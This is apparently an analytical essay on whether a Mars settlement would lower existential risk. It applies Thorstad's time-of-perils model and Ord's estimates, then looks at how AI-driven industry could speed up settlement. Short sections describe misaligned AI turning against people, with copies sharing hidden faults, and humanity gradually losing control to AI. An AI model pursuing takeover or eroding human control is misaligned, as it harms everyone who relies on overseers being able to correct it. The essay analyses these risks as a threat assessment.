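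A settlement that housed a country's data centres would be a military target in a war over AI. Leicht expects in *Escape velocity* that developers could put much of the new computing capacity of the 2030s in space. Companies would probably want their computers close to their customers, in orbit or on the Moon, so a settlement on Mars is less likely to be attacked.

The settlement would add little protection against extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors on Earth anyway. It could do more to help those survivors recover, because it would still have working laboratories, complete technical records and people trained in trades that Earth had lost. The settlers could send instructions by radio even if they couldn't send much equipment.

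### Permanent dictatorship

AI could also let a small group take power and keep it for good. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to obey, and AI could replace them all. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. She warns that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than this.

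If the settlement belonged to the state or company that seized power, the new rulers would control it from the first day. An independent settlement could disobey them and, being self-sufficient, survive an embargo, but it would face an opponent with nearly all of humanity's industry. *How to make the future better* argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's unowned resources. Those resources might provide a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, enough to dominate everyone else without a war. The settlers could remain free on a small part of Mars while the dictatorship took everything around them.

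Distance would protect free people better if they lived around other stars. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that widespread space settlement could make defence permanently stronger than attack. That would protect dictators too, since outsiders could not overthrow them. For this reason, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* counts the settlement of space, along with a global concentration of power, among the events that could shape the future for an extremely long time.

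The Mars settlement might also become a dictatorship without any help from Earth, because whoever controls the air supply can threaten every resident. It would then be no hedge against tyranny on Earth. *From territorial scale to distributed agency* summarises Deudney's warning that power could plausibly become extremely centralised in isolated colonies with few resources. Waller (2024) uses the history of colonies on Earth to examine what sort of authoritarian government is most likely to form in space settlements.

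### Gradual loss of control

People could lose control to AI gradually, without a coup or an attack. Companies, governments and households might hand over one task after another because AI did it better, until people lacked the skills or power to take the decisions back. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes this as a slower alternative to a sudden takeover, and presents humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction as possible outcomes of both.

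Settlers would probably follow the same path, perhaps faster. They would be short of workers, and many jobs on Mars would be dangerous, so they would have strong reasons to let AI do as much as possible. *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* predicts that AI will be essential in space, including in life support, and warns that relying on it there would create new risks that few people appreciate. Cutting off contact with Earth would help little, because no single event would show the settlers when to do it. By the time they could see how the process had ended on Earth, they might have relied on the same systems for decades.

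### The AI systems already in the settlement

If the settlers run their air and power systems with AI from Earth, they bring any hidden faults in it to Mars. Copies of a model share the same training, so a misaligned model that turned against people on Earth might do the same on Mars, even if the settlers had stopped receiving radio signals from Earth years before.

This is a serious problem for Rendall's suggestion that settlers use their own superintelligent AI to keep other AI out. In this case, the settlement is older than transformative AI, so the settlers could not have brought one with them. They would have to import it from Earth or train it themselves, and training it would take enormous numbers of advanced chips that they could not make. An imported AI would come from the same companies as the AI it was supposed to keep out, and would probably have been trained with the same methods.

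The settlers would be safer with less AI. Simple control programs can run the pumps and reactors, and engineers can test such programs far more thoroughly than a large AI model. The settlers could keep more capable models on separate computers with no connection to life support, and refuse updates from Earth. These precautions would require a lot of labour, and a settlement that took them would grow more slowly than one that used AI freely. The precautions would protect against shared faults and software sent by radio, but not against a physical attack.

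### More places to build dangerous AI

Settlement could also increase the danger from AI by giving people more places to build it. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that in a galaxy with enough independent civilisations, one will almost inevitably create something able to destroy all the others, unless they share an extremely effective system of government. If each of *n* settlements has a chance *p* of creating such a thing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent for ten settlements and 63 percent for a hundred.

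The formula is misleading for a single settlement on Mars because it treats every settlement as equally dangerous. The chance that someone builds dangerous AI depends mainly on how many researchers and chips are devoted to it, and Earth would have nearly all of both for generations. A Martian city with a few simple chip factories would barely add to the risk.

A long international pause could change that. If governments had banned advanced AI on Earth, a settlement months away from the nearest inspector would be an attractive place to break the ban. Governments could still enforce the ban at the launch pad as long as the settlers had to import their chips. Once the settlers could make their own, the independence that the settlement was built to achieve would make the ban much harder to enforce.

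### How much of the danger a settlement removes

The table below gives a rough idea of a settlement's value, assuming a 20 percent chance that the AI transition ends in an existential catastrophe. Every figure is an illustrative guess.

| Failure | Chance without a settlement | Chance that the settlement survives and stays free | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 8% | 5% | 0.4 points |
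| Gradual loss of control | 4% | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Permanent dictatorship | 4% | 10% | 0.4 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 70% | 2.1 points |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 70% | 0.7 points |
| Total | 20% | | 3.8 points |

On these guesses, the settlement removes a little under a fifth of the risk. Nearly three quarters of that benefit comes from pandemics and war, which together make up only a fifth of the risk. If we assumed that no pandemic could kill everyone, and moved the three points for pandemics to takeover, the settlement would remove less than a tenth of the risk.

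Thorstad is therefore right that settlement would not bring the manyfold drop in risk needed to end the time of perils. It would still be a good hedge against a plague, and against a war if the settlement had no military value. It would protect against dictatorship only if the settlers governed themselves freely and Earth's rulers left them alone. It would offer almost no protection against misaligned AI or the gradual loss of human control, the dangers that most distinguish the AI transition from earlier ones.

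## Whether the end of the perilous period depends on AI alone

Advanced AI might end the time of perils, but a settlement would not. Although AI is one of the largest dangers, it could remove most of the others if it goes well. It is much less certain that AI could do this without help from governments.

The time of perils model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows why it matters so much how soon the danger ends and how safe the world is afterwards.

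### How the model works

In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and an existential catastrophe ends all value for good. The other quantities are:

- *r*, the risk of an existential catastrophe per century during the time of perils, which Thorstad sets at 20 percent;
- *N*, the number of centuries the time of perils lasts, counting this one;
- *q*, the post-peril risk per century, which stays the same forever;
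- *f*, the fraction by which somebody cuts this century's risk. If *f* is 0.1, the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent, and later centuries are as dangerous as before.

Once the time of perils is over, the expected value of the future is

*S* = *v* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If the risk falls to 0.1 percent after the perilous period, *S* is worth 999 centuries. The future would be worth only 4 centuries if the risk stayed at 20 percent forever.

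The value of cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*.

The first term is the extra value humanity can expect during the time of perils, and it is always less than a tenth of a century when *f* is 0.1. The second term is the extra value from reaching safety, where *f* × *r* is the drop in this century's risk, (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and *S* is the value of what comes after them.

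With a 10 percent cut, a time of perils lasting two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent, the first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or 15.98. Together they come to about 16 centuries' worth of value. The paper's table agrees with the formula, but its main text mistakenly gives 160 centuries, which is the right figure for a post-peril risk ten times lower.

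| Post-peril risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same 10 percent cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would have about a one in seventy chance of surviving the other nineteen. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to be very careful if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

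The same arithmetic makes settlement less likely to be what ends the time of perils. On the central estimate, a settlement becomes self-sufficient in 2140, early enough if one settlement could end the danger. But the widely spread settlement that Thorstad thinks could protect people from human-made dangers is many millennia away. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, humanity has about a one in 800 chance of lasting even three millennia. Something else would have to lower the risk first, and that would end the time of perils before settlement could.

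Settling space could also make later centuries more valuable, since more people could live in them, although this growth would not make survival more likely. In an appendix, Thorstad considers a civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed, so that the value of each century grows with the volume of space it has settled. If the risk stayed at 20 percent forever, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 60 centuries with this growth, compared with 0.1 without it. Thorstad doubts that people would expand so single-mindedly, and he notes that the figures fall sharply if expansion starts late.

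### The most a settlement could remove

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
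| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

A perfect settlement that removed every risk in the table except AI would cut the total from one in six to one in ten, or by 40 percent. That would be a major achievement, but ending the time of perils in Thorstad's main example requires a much larger cut, from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, a factor of 200.

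A real settlement would remove less risk. Ord's "other" dangers include hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets, and space travel could make the latter more likely. The settlement would also come late, since Ord's hundred years end around 2120, two decades before the central settlement date. If settlers became independent by 2065 and the risk were the same every year, even a perfect settlement would be in place for only 55 of the hundred years and would remove less than 4 percentage points of risk.

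Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow. The post also notes that Ord never defines exactly what his one-in-ten estimate for AI covers. It might include only AI that seizes power, or also AI that obeys a malicious owner. If it leaves out the second, the total risk from AI is higher.

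The next table shows how much this matters for settlement, assuming that the risks are independent. The combined risk from everything other than AI stays at 7.4 percent, which gives Ord's total of one in six when AI risk is 10 percent.

| Risk from AI | Total risk | Most a settlement could remove | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.2% | 7.2 points | 71% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 6.7 points | 40% |
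| 30% | 35.2% | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 3.7 points | 7% |

Some recent estimates belong near the bottom of this table. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, a figure quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Paul Christiano gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, as *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports. Harford suspects that people make up such numbers because the real question has too many parts to keep in mind. That suspicion is reasonable, but the table doesn't depend on any single number. The more dangerous someone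 thinks AI is, the smaller the share of the danger a settlement could remove.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his own risk estimates and said that none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expected the number of warheads to start growing again. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes in both directions. For example, researchers had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, much faster than any earlier vaccine, but AI was making it easier to learn how to engineer a virus. Even if nuclear risk had tripled, a perfect settlement could remove only about 0.2 percentage points more risk than before.

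In the November 2025 podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative" than when he wrote the book. He still thought AI could stall or turn out to be fairly easy to align.

### Dangers that build up and dangers that pass

Some risks accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them, while others come all at once during a dangerous change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes this distinction from Bostrom and calls them state risks and step risks. An asteroid strike is a state risk because every additional year brings another small chance of one. The creation of the first superintelligent AI is a step risk because humanity faces the danger once, and waiting another century afterwards does not add to it.

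A settlement can lower a state risk whenever it is finished, because it protects against whatever happens from then on, but it can lower a step risk only if it is ready before the step. If superintelligent AI arrives in the 2030s and goes well, a settlement completed in 2140 will not have helped people through that transition.

Ord's estimates of the risk from natural dangers, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3 percent per century, or 0.003 percent a year. If these were the only state risks, even a perfect settlement would reduce risk very little. Most of the non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which McAleese also treats as step risks.

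It is doubtful that the end of the danger from pandemics depends on AI alone. Once people can design a virus able to kill nearly everyone, somebody could release one in any year until defences catch up. Counting Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics as a state risk raises the total state risk to about 3.7 percent per century, more than eleven times the total without it. A settlement that arrives after the AI transition is therefore useful mainly if engineered pandemics remain a danger for a long time.

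McAleese uses the distinction to ask whether to delay AI. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much AI risk as it would add in state risks. But people would also face the step risks from other new technologies without help from advanced AI, and on Ord's figures these total about 8 percent. Delaying AI until 2140, the central estimate for settlement, would add less than half a percent in state risks but expose people to most of that 8 percent.

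If advanced AI goes well, it could shorten the perilous period. It might design vaccines within days, detect secret weapons programmes or deflect asteroids. If it did all this in the 2030s or 2040s, it would remove many state risks long before a settlement was ready to protect against them.

However, superintelligent AI is a step risk only if people have to get through the transition once. McAleese describes a worst case in which computer hardware becomes so cheap that anyone can build a superintelligence at home. Any new system could then be misaligned, and AI would become a state risk, possibly a very high one. To prevent this, either the first aligned system or the world's governments would have to stop people from building dangerous systems.

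### If AI settles everything

On one view, aligned superintelligence would end the time of perils by itself. In Bostrom's version, AI could bring civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. A reader of Thorstad's work argued for the same conclusion from Thorstad's own point that a superintelligent AI could kill people on every planet. If it could, then an aligned one should be able to protect them on every planet. On this argument, settlement would be nearly useless against misaligned AI and unnecessary once people had aligned AI.

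Thorstad replied that he was leaving questions about AI open. He also pointed out that Ord's estimates for other human-made dangers add up to nearly as much as his estimate for AI. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests three other ways the time of perils might end: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. He finds none of them convincing and sets AI aside as too difficult to cover in the same paper.

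His own formula shows how much this leaves out. Suppose AI has some chance of ending the time of perils this century and lowering the risk to 0.1 percent per century, and that the risk otherwise stays at 20 percent forever. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries if AI ends the danger, and 0.1 if it doesn't. With a one in ten chance, the cut is worth 2.1 centuries on average. Even a one in 200 chance doubles the cut's value, from 0.1 to 0.2.

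This doesn't affect Thorstad's argument against settlement, which depends on what settlers could do about human-made dangers, not on other ways the danger might end. His broader conclusion, that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support, is much weaker. It holds only for someone who is almost certain that AI won't end the danger, and he gives no reason to be. Pessimists about existential risk usually count AI as one of its main causes, so a model that includes AI's dangers but none of its possible benefits is incomplete.

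But the reader's argument is also incomplete. An AI protecting Mars would fail if even one attack by another AI succeeded. The easiest way to prevent that would be to stop anyone from preparing an attack, which would require close surveillance of every laboratory, rocket and data centre. McAleese thinks that universal surveillance or much better global coordination might be necessary if technology ever allowed anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. People might refuse to let the protective AI watch them so closely. If they agreed, its owners could abuse that power, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

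A settlement could protect against the failure of such a guardian only if it were outside the guardian's control, but then settlers could build the weapons the guardian exists to prevent. A guardian that took this job seriously would probably not allow an independent settlement.

### If weapons and rival powers remain

AI could also go well in the narrow sense that it does what its owners want, without bringing those owners under a common authority. Several governments might each use obedient superintelligent AI to design new weapons, and people could still destroy themselves without any AI rebelling. Divided control of this kind seems at least as likely as a single authority, given that several companies in at least two rival countries are now developing advanced AI.

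The post-peril risk might then be 1 percent per century or more. Strictly speaking, a high enough risk would mean that the time of perils had not ended. A settlement could be useful for a very long time in such a world, because it would lower the risk in every later century as well as in this one. Thorstad also has a formula for a permanent cut. If the risk is *r* in every century, reducing it by the fraction *f* in all of them is worth

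(*v* / *r*) × *f* / (1 − *f*).

The table applies this to a settlement that permanently halves the risk. It also shows how much value people would lose if the settlement were finished a century later.

| Risk per century without a settlement | Value of the future, in centuries | Gain from halving the risk forever | Lost through a century's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
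| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 1 |

Halving the risk roughly doubles the length of the future humanity can expect. Halving a small risk is therefore worth more than halving a large one, because the expected future is already longer when the risk is small.

The last column matters more for the order of arrival. If the risk stays at 20 percent, finishing the settlement a century late loses a fifth of the benefit. If AI or good government has already reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, the same delay loses only a thousandth. So a settlement could be worth a great deal after a successful AI transition, but there would be little reason to hurry.

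A settlement might not halve the risk, because it would have to remain independent for thousands of centuries and keep protecting people against whatever weapons they invented. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could affect risks so far in the future. A settlement's distance from Earth is more durable than an institution, but its willingness to stay out of Earth's wars may not be.

Settlement might also raise the risk. Thorstad notes that some scholars expect it to cause military conflict. Doubling a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent would cut the value of the future from 999 centuries to 499. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Ord thinks developing this technology could create more danger than it removes, because people would probably use it for mining and war. Settlers who mined asteroids would also be able to push them towards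 Earth.

A stronger argument for having many settlements is that extinction risk might keep falling as humanity grew, because a disaster would have to destroy more and more independent groups. Some readers raised this objection to Thorstad's model, which keeps the risk constant after the perilous period and so makes extinction practically certain in the long run. If the risk started at 1 percent per century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If it stayed at 1 percent, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred centuries.

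Thorstad answered that the risk would have to fall quickly and indefinitely, and that such a fall needs an explanation. A growing number of settlements could explain a fall in the risk from asteroids, plagues and local wars, but not from a danger that spreads to every settlement, such as misaligned AI. A larger civilisation would also contain more people able to create such a danger. Dispersal would therefore be most valuable if people had already solved AI alignment.

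### If institutions decide

AI might change the world gradually, and laws, treaties and moral norms might determine how dangerous it becomes. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to spread at a pace set by people and organisations, and Ord has become one of the main defenders of a similar view about safety. He calls the end of the time of perils existential security, when existential risk is low and stays low. He expects it to come from norms, treaties and new forms of international government, and says that substantial progress could take decades.

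In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. He also argued that superintelligence might at first resemble a brilliant graduate without work experience. It could learn mathematics inside a data centre, but to run a large company it might need to build trust with people and live through a few business cycles. He thought the need for such experience could cause a delay of six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

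Such a delay would give governments time to act, and Ord is hopeful about what they could do. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence that would continue until society found a compelling reason to lift it. In response to doubts that such an agreement could be verified, he describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their bomber fleets by sawing aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He also notes that many intellectuals around 1900 assumed people would breed genetically superior humans as soon as they knew how. People have since gained much of the necessary knowledge, but moral attitudes changed and almost nobody has tried.

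These are good examples of restraint, though neither involved giving up anything as valuable as superintelligence would be. *The Precipice Revisited* also contains evidence against Ord's optimism. Before COVID-19, he had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did so for a few months, then divided along the usual national and political lines. Spending on protection against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. At about the same time, a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of charitable funding for nuclear arms reduction ended its support.

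Thorstad objects more generally that Sagan and Ord both hope humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail why it would or how much safer that would make it. Thorstad considers what would happen if the nations united. Some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do, and might care up to twenty times as much about existential risk. Even if that reduced the risk twentyfold, a risk of 20 percent per century would fall only to 1 percent. In the top row of Thorstad's table, which covers that level of risk, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is never worth more than 1.6 centuries.

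Growing wealth might do more to end the perilous period. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, existential risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis. If AI made the world rich within a few decades, people might reach the safer stage much sooner than Aschenbrenner expected.

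But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, and Thorstad objects that engineered viruses and misaligned AI come from new technology. AI that made people richer by speeding up research would also create new dangers. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In practice, every country would prefer to let others pay, because it would benefit from their spending anyway.

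A gradual transition gives settlers more time, but probably not enough. Suppose the risk from AI were spread evenly over a century, from 2031 to 2131. A settlement completed in 2065, the early date, would exist for about two-thirds of that century and could protect people from plagues and wars that AI helped to cause. A settlement completed in 2140, the central date, would come nine years after the century ended.

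## How AI could speed up the building of settlements

The settlement dates of 2065 and 2140 are based on people doing most of the building with ordinary machines. If transformative AI arrives first, it could shorten the work by doing research settlers need, such as designing reliable sealed habitats and small chemical plants, and by controlling robots that build factories, which would then build more robots. The robots could make the larger difference, because a settlement needs an enormous mass of equipment in a place with almost no workers.

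### From automated thinking to automated factories

An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how one might happen. They call the paper a rough research note.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the speed-up to begin with AI directing human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked and plan how whole factories run. They estimate that this would roughly double what the average worker produces, and that better management would triple what the average firm produces. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double output again. Together, these gains multiply output by 12, which they round to a tenfold increase. That may be too high, because the best firms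 owe some of their lead to equipment, locations and customers that other firms can't copy.

AI-directed labour would help settlers mainly through work done on Earth, such as launching cargo, because the Moon and Mars have no workforce for AI to direct. Carrying Musk's million tonnes of cargo to Mars over twenty years would take roughly ten times as many launches a year as the world made in 2025, with five tankers for each ship.

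Next, robots would replace the manual workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, so the network as a whole would reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Growth would then no longer depend on the number of people available, so machines could build a settlement by themselves.

Eventually, very small machines might replace larger ones in industry, because small things can reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the fastest possible doubling time for industry is days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of their account, since industry must also build complex things like nuclear reactors, which fruit flies can't do. Settlement doesn't depend on it, because ordinary automated factories would grow much faster than anything people could build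 by hand.

AI would automate thinking before it sped up physical growth. Office work produces documents and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. AI research also takes place almost entirely on computers, so it isn't delayed by parts that jam or wear out. Robots improve more slowly too. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, and that of AI algorithms every year or less. Finally, a company can run millions of copies of a newly trained model at once, but it would need years to build a million robots, even if it had a perfect design. AI that outperforms human experts could therefore exist for years before robots could build a city on Mars.

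### How fast factories could copy themselves

The doubling time is how long a stock of machines takes to produce an equal number of new machines. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would be about a year at first, with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

One way to estimate how long factories would take to double is to divide their value by the value of what they make in a year. A billion-dollar factory that made a billion dollars' worth of new machinery a year could reproduce itself in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of output, which implies a doubling time of about two years.

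Those figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives manufacturing output of about $2.3 trillion for 2022, in 2017 prices, and NIST's *U.S. Production* gives $2.9 trillion for 2025, in current prices. The Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts the fixed assets of all private businesses at $33.7 trillion in 2022, so $5.4 trillion is a plausible share for manufacturing. The mistake doesn't change the result, because it affects both numbers equally. Davidson and Hadshar also print the formula upside down, as output divided by capital, but calculate correctly.

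They then adjust the two-year doubling time. The calculation leaves out human labour, very roughly half the cost of production, but they think automated factories would more than compensate by running day and night. AI management might also make the machines two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked 24 hours a day, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

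But that price assumes the factory already exists. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years of production, it would have to recover that cost in one year for the robots to double annually. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

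The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rely on guesses about how much AI would raise productivity. The note is also inconsistent, with a suggested figure of about one year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, although human labour limited that growth.

A more serious problem for settlement is that both methods use prices on Earth. An American factory buys electricity, steel and transport from other companies. The first machines on the Moon would have to build the mines and power stations as well, so they would probably take longer to copy themselves.

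### A century of research in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, while the amount of research AI could do grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and each unit of that power does about ten times as much work. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI does as much as people, the total would grow at nearly AI's pace.

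Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and it doesn't speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

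Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and drug trials can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that total progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. They add that AI could design better experiments, learn more from old data and replace some tests with simulations. To be safe, they assume these delays raise the required growth in AI research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth they project.

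This is a good answer for technology as a whole but a weaker one for settlement. Settlers need every vital system to work, and a breakthrough in mathematics won't make up for a faulty air filter. Progress in the slowest essential field therefore matters more to them than average progress across all fields.

Still, settlers need a lot of ordinary engineering that hasn't been done. Nobody has yet tried to list every part a settlement needs. AI could make that list, then redesign the machines to use fewer parts. It could also compare thousands of layouts for a small chip factory in simulation and have the best ones built and tested on Earth. If AI did this well, the first robots on Mars would arrive with designs that would have taken human engineers decades to produce.

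### From a few machines to a lunar industry

While at NASA, the physicist Philip Metzger developed the most detailed plan for growing an industry off Earth. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models an industry that starts on the Moon with a few machines and ends up making everything it needs. A 1980 NASA study proposed landing a 100-tonne factory that could copy most of itself. Metzger and colleagues would instead start with equipment too simple to copy itself and improve it over several generations.

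The proposed first set of machines would weigh about 7.7 tonnes. It would include five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots to assemble the parts. People on Earth would operate the robots at first. The set would process about 20 kilograms of lunar soil an hour and make 4 kilograms of parts.

| Generation | What the industry can make on the Moon | What it still needs from Earth | Who controls the robots |
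|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics and solar cells | Complete machines | People |
| 2 | The same materials, in larger amounts | Finished boxes of electronics | People |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber and the simplest electronic parts | Most electronics | People |
| 3 | Simple fabrics, more chemicals and circuit boards | Chips, and 10% of electronics overall | People, with some trials of autonomy |
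| 4 | Advanced materials and machines for printing chips | 5% of electronics | The robots, under close supervision |
| 5 | Chips and robots | 1% of electronics | The robots, under loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing | The robots, almost entirely |

The second generation is worse than the first because its machines are made of weak alloys and have to be about 2.5 times as heavy as the ones from Earth. Later generations improve as the refineries do. Chips are the last parts the industry makes for itself, because the equipment for making them is so complex. But it can't import them for long, since the cargo from Earth would have to grow as fast as the industry.

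Metzger and colleagues found that, with two years between generations, landing a total of 41 tonnes could produce up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoid robots. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. Metzger's later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), gives the larger result as up to 100,000 tonnes from 42 tonnes landed. He gives the ratio as more than 20,000 to 1, but those figures work out to about 2,400 to 1.

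Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and small changes in their assumptions have large effects. For example, reducing the time with usable sunlight from 70 to 40 percent of each month cuts the industry's net growth by more than a factor of ten. They also assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, one generation might need ten years to build the next, and all six steps could take sixty years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds instead and casting the parts in them, which would be much faster.

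The plan doesn't require transformative AI. Metzger thinks existing robots are good enough for the early stages. By the end, the robots would need to learn from trial and error, an ability he compares to a mouse's. He estimates that the whole project would take two to four decades. The industrial hardware would cost $17 billion to $60 billion by his estimate, even if it cost as much per tonne as the space station. In his view, the main obstacle is persuading people that the idea is realistic.

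More capable AI could solve the plan's problem with repairs. Metzger expects frequent breakdowns because engineers have little experience of running mines and factories on the Moon. When he wrote, robots could not yet find and fix each other's faults, so he wanted astronauts nearby. AI as good as human experts could work out why a machine had failed, redesign the part and send the new design to every printer. It could also control thousands of robots without thousands of human operators.

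AI that lets robots work without human control would be even more valuable on Mars than on the Moon. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and come back, so people on Earth can operate lunar robots. A signal to Mars and back takes at least six minutes, so robots there would have to do most of their work on their own.

Metzger also argues that putting colonies on Mars would not by itself make humanity a two-planet species, because the colonies would still depend on Earth. He would first build a self-supporting industry in space, then use it to prepare Mars for large numbers of people. Musk plans to send people and factories to Mars together, so the settlers' lives would depend on the factories from the start.

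### From 100 tonnes to a million

Suppose robots start with 100 tonnes of machinery, about the cargo of one Starship, and use it to make more until they have a million tonnes, the amount Musk would otherwise ship to Mars. The stock has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13.3 doublings.

The doubling time may fall as the robots improve. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before the doubling time halves. The figure for the economy as a whole is about three. The table shows how long the growth would take if the doubling time stayed constant and if it halved after every five or three doublings.

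| Doubling time at the start | If it stays constant | If it halves after every five doublings | If it halves after every three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 27 years | 17 years | 11 years |
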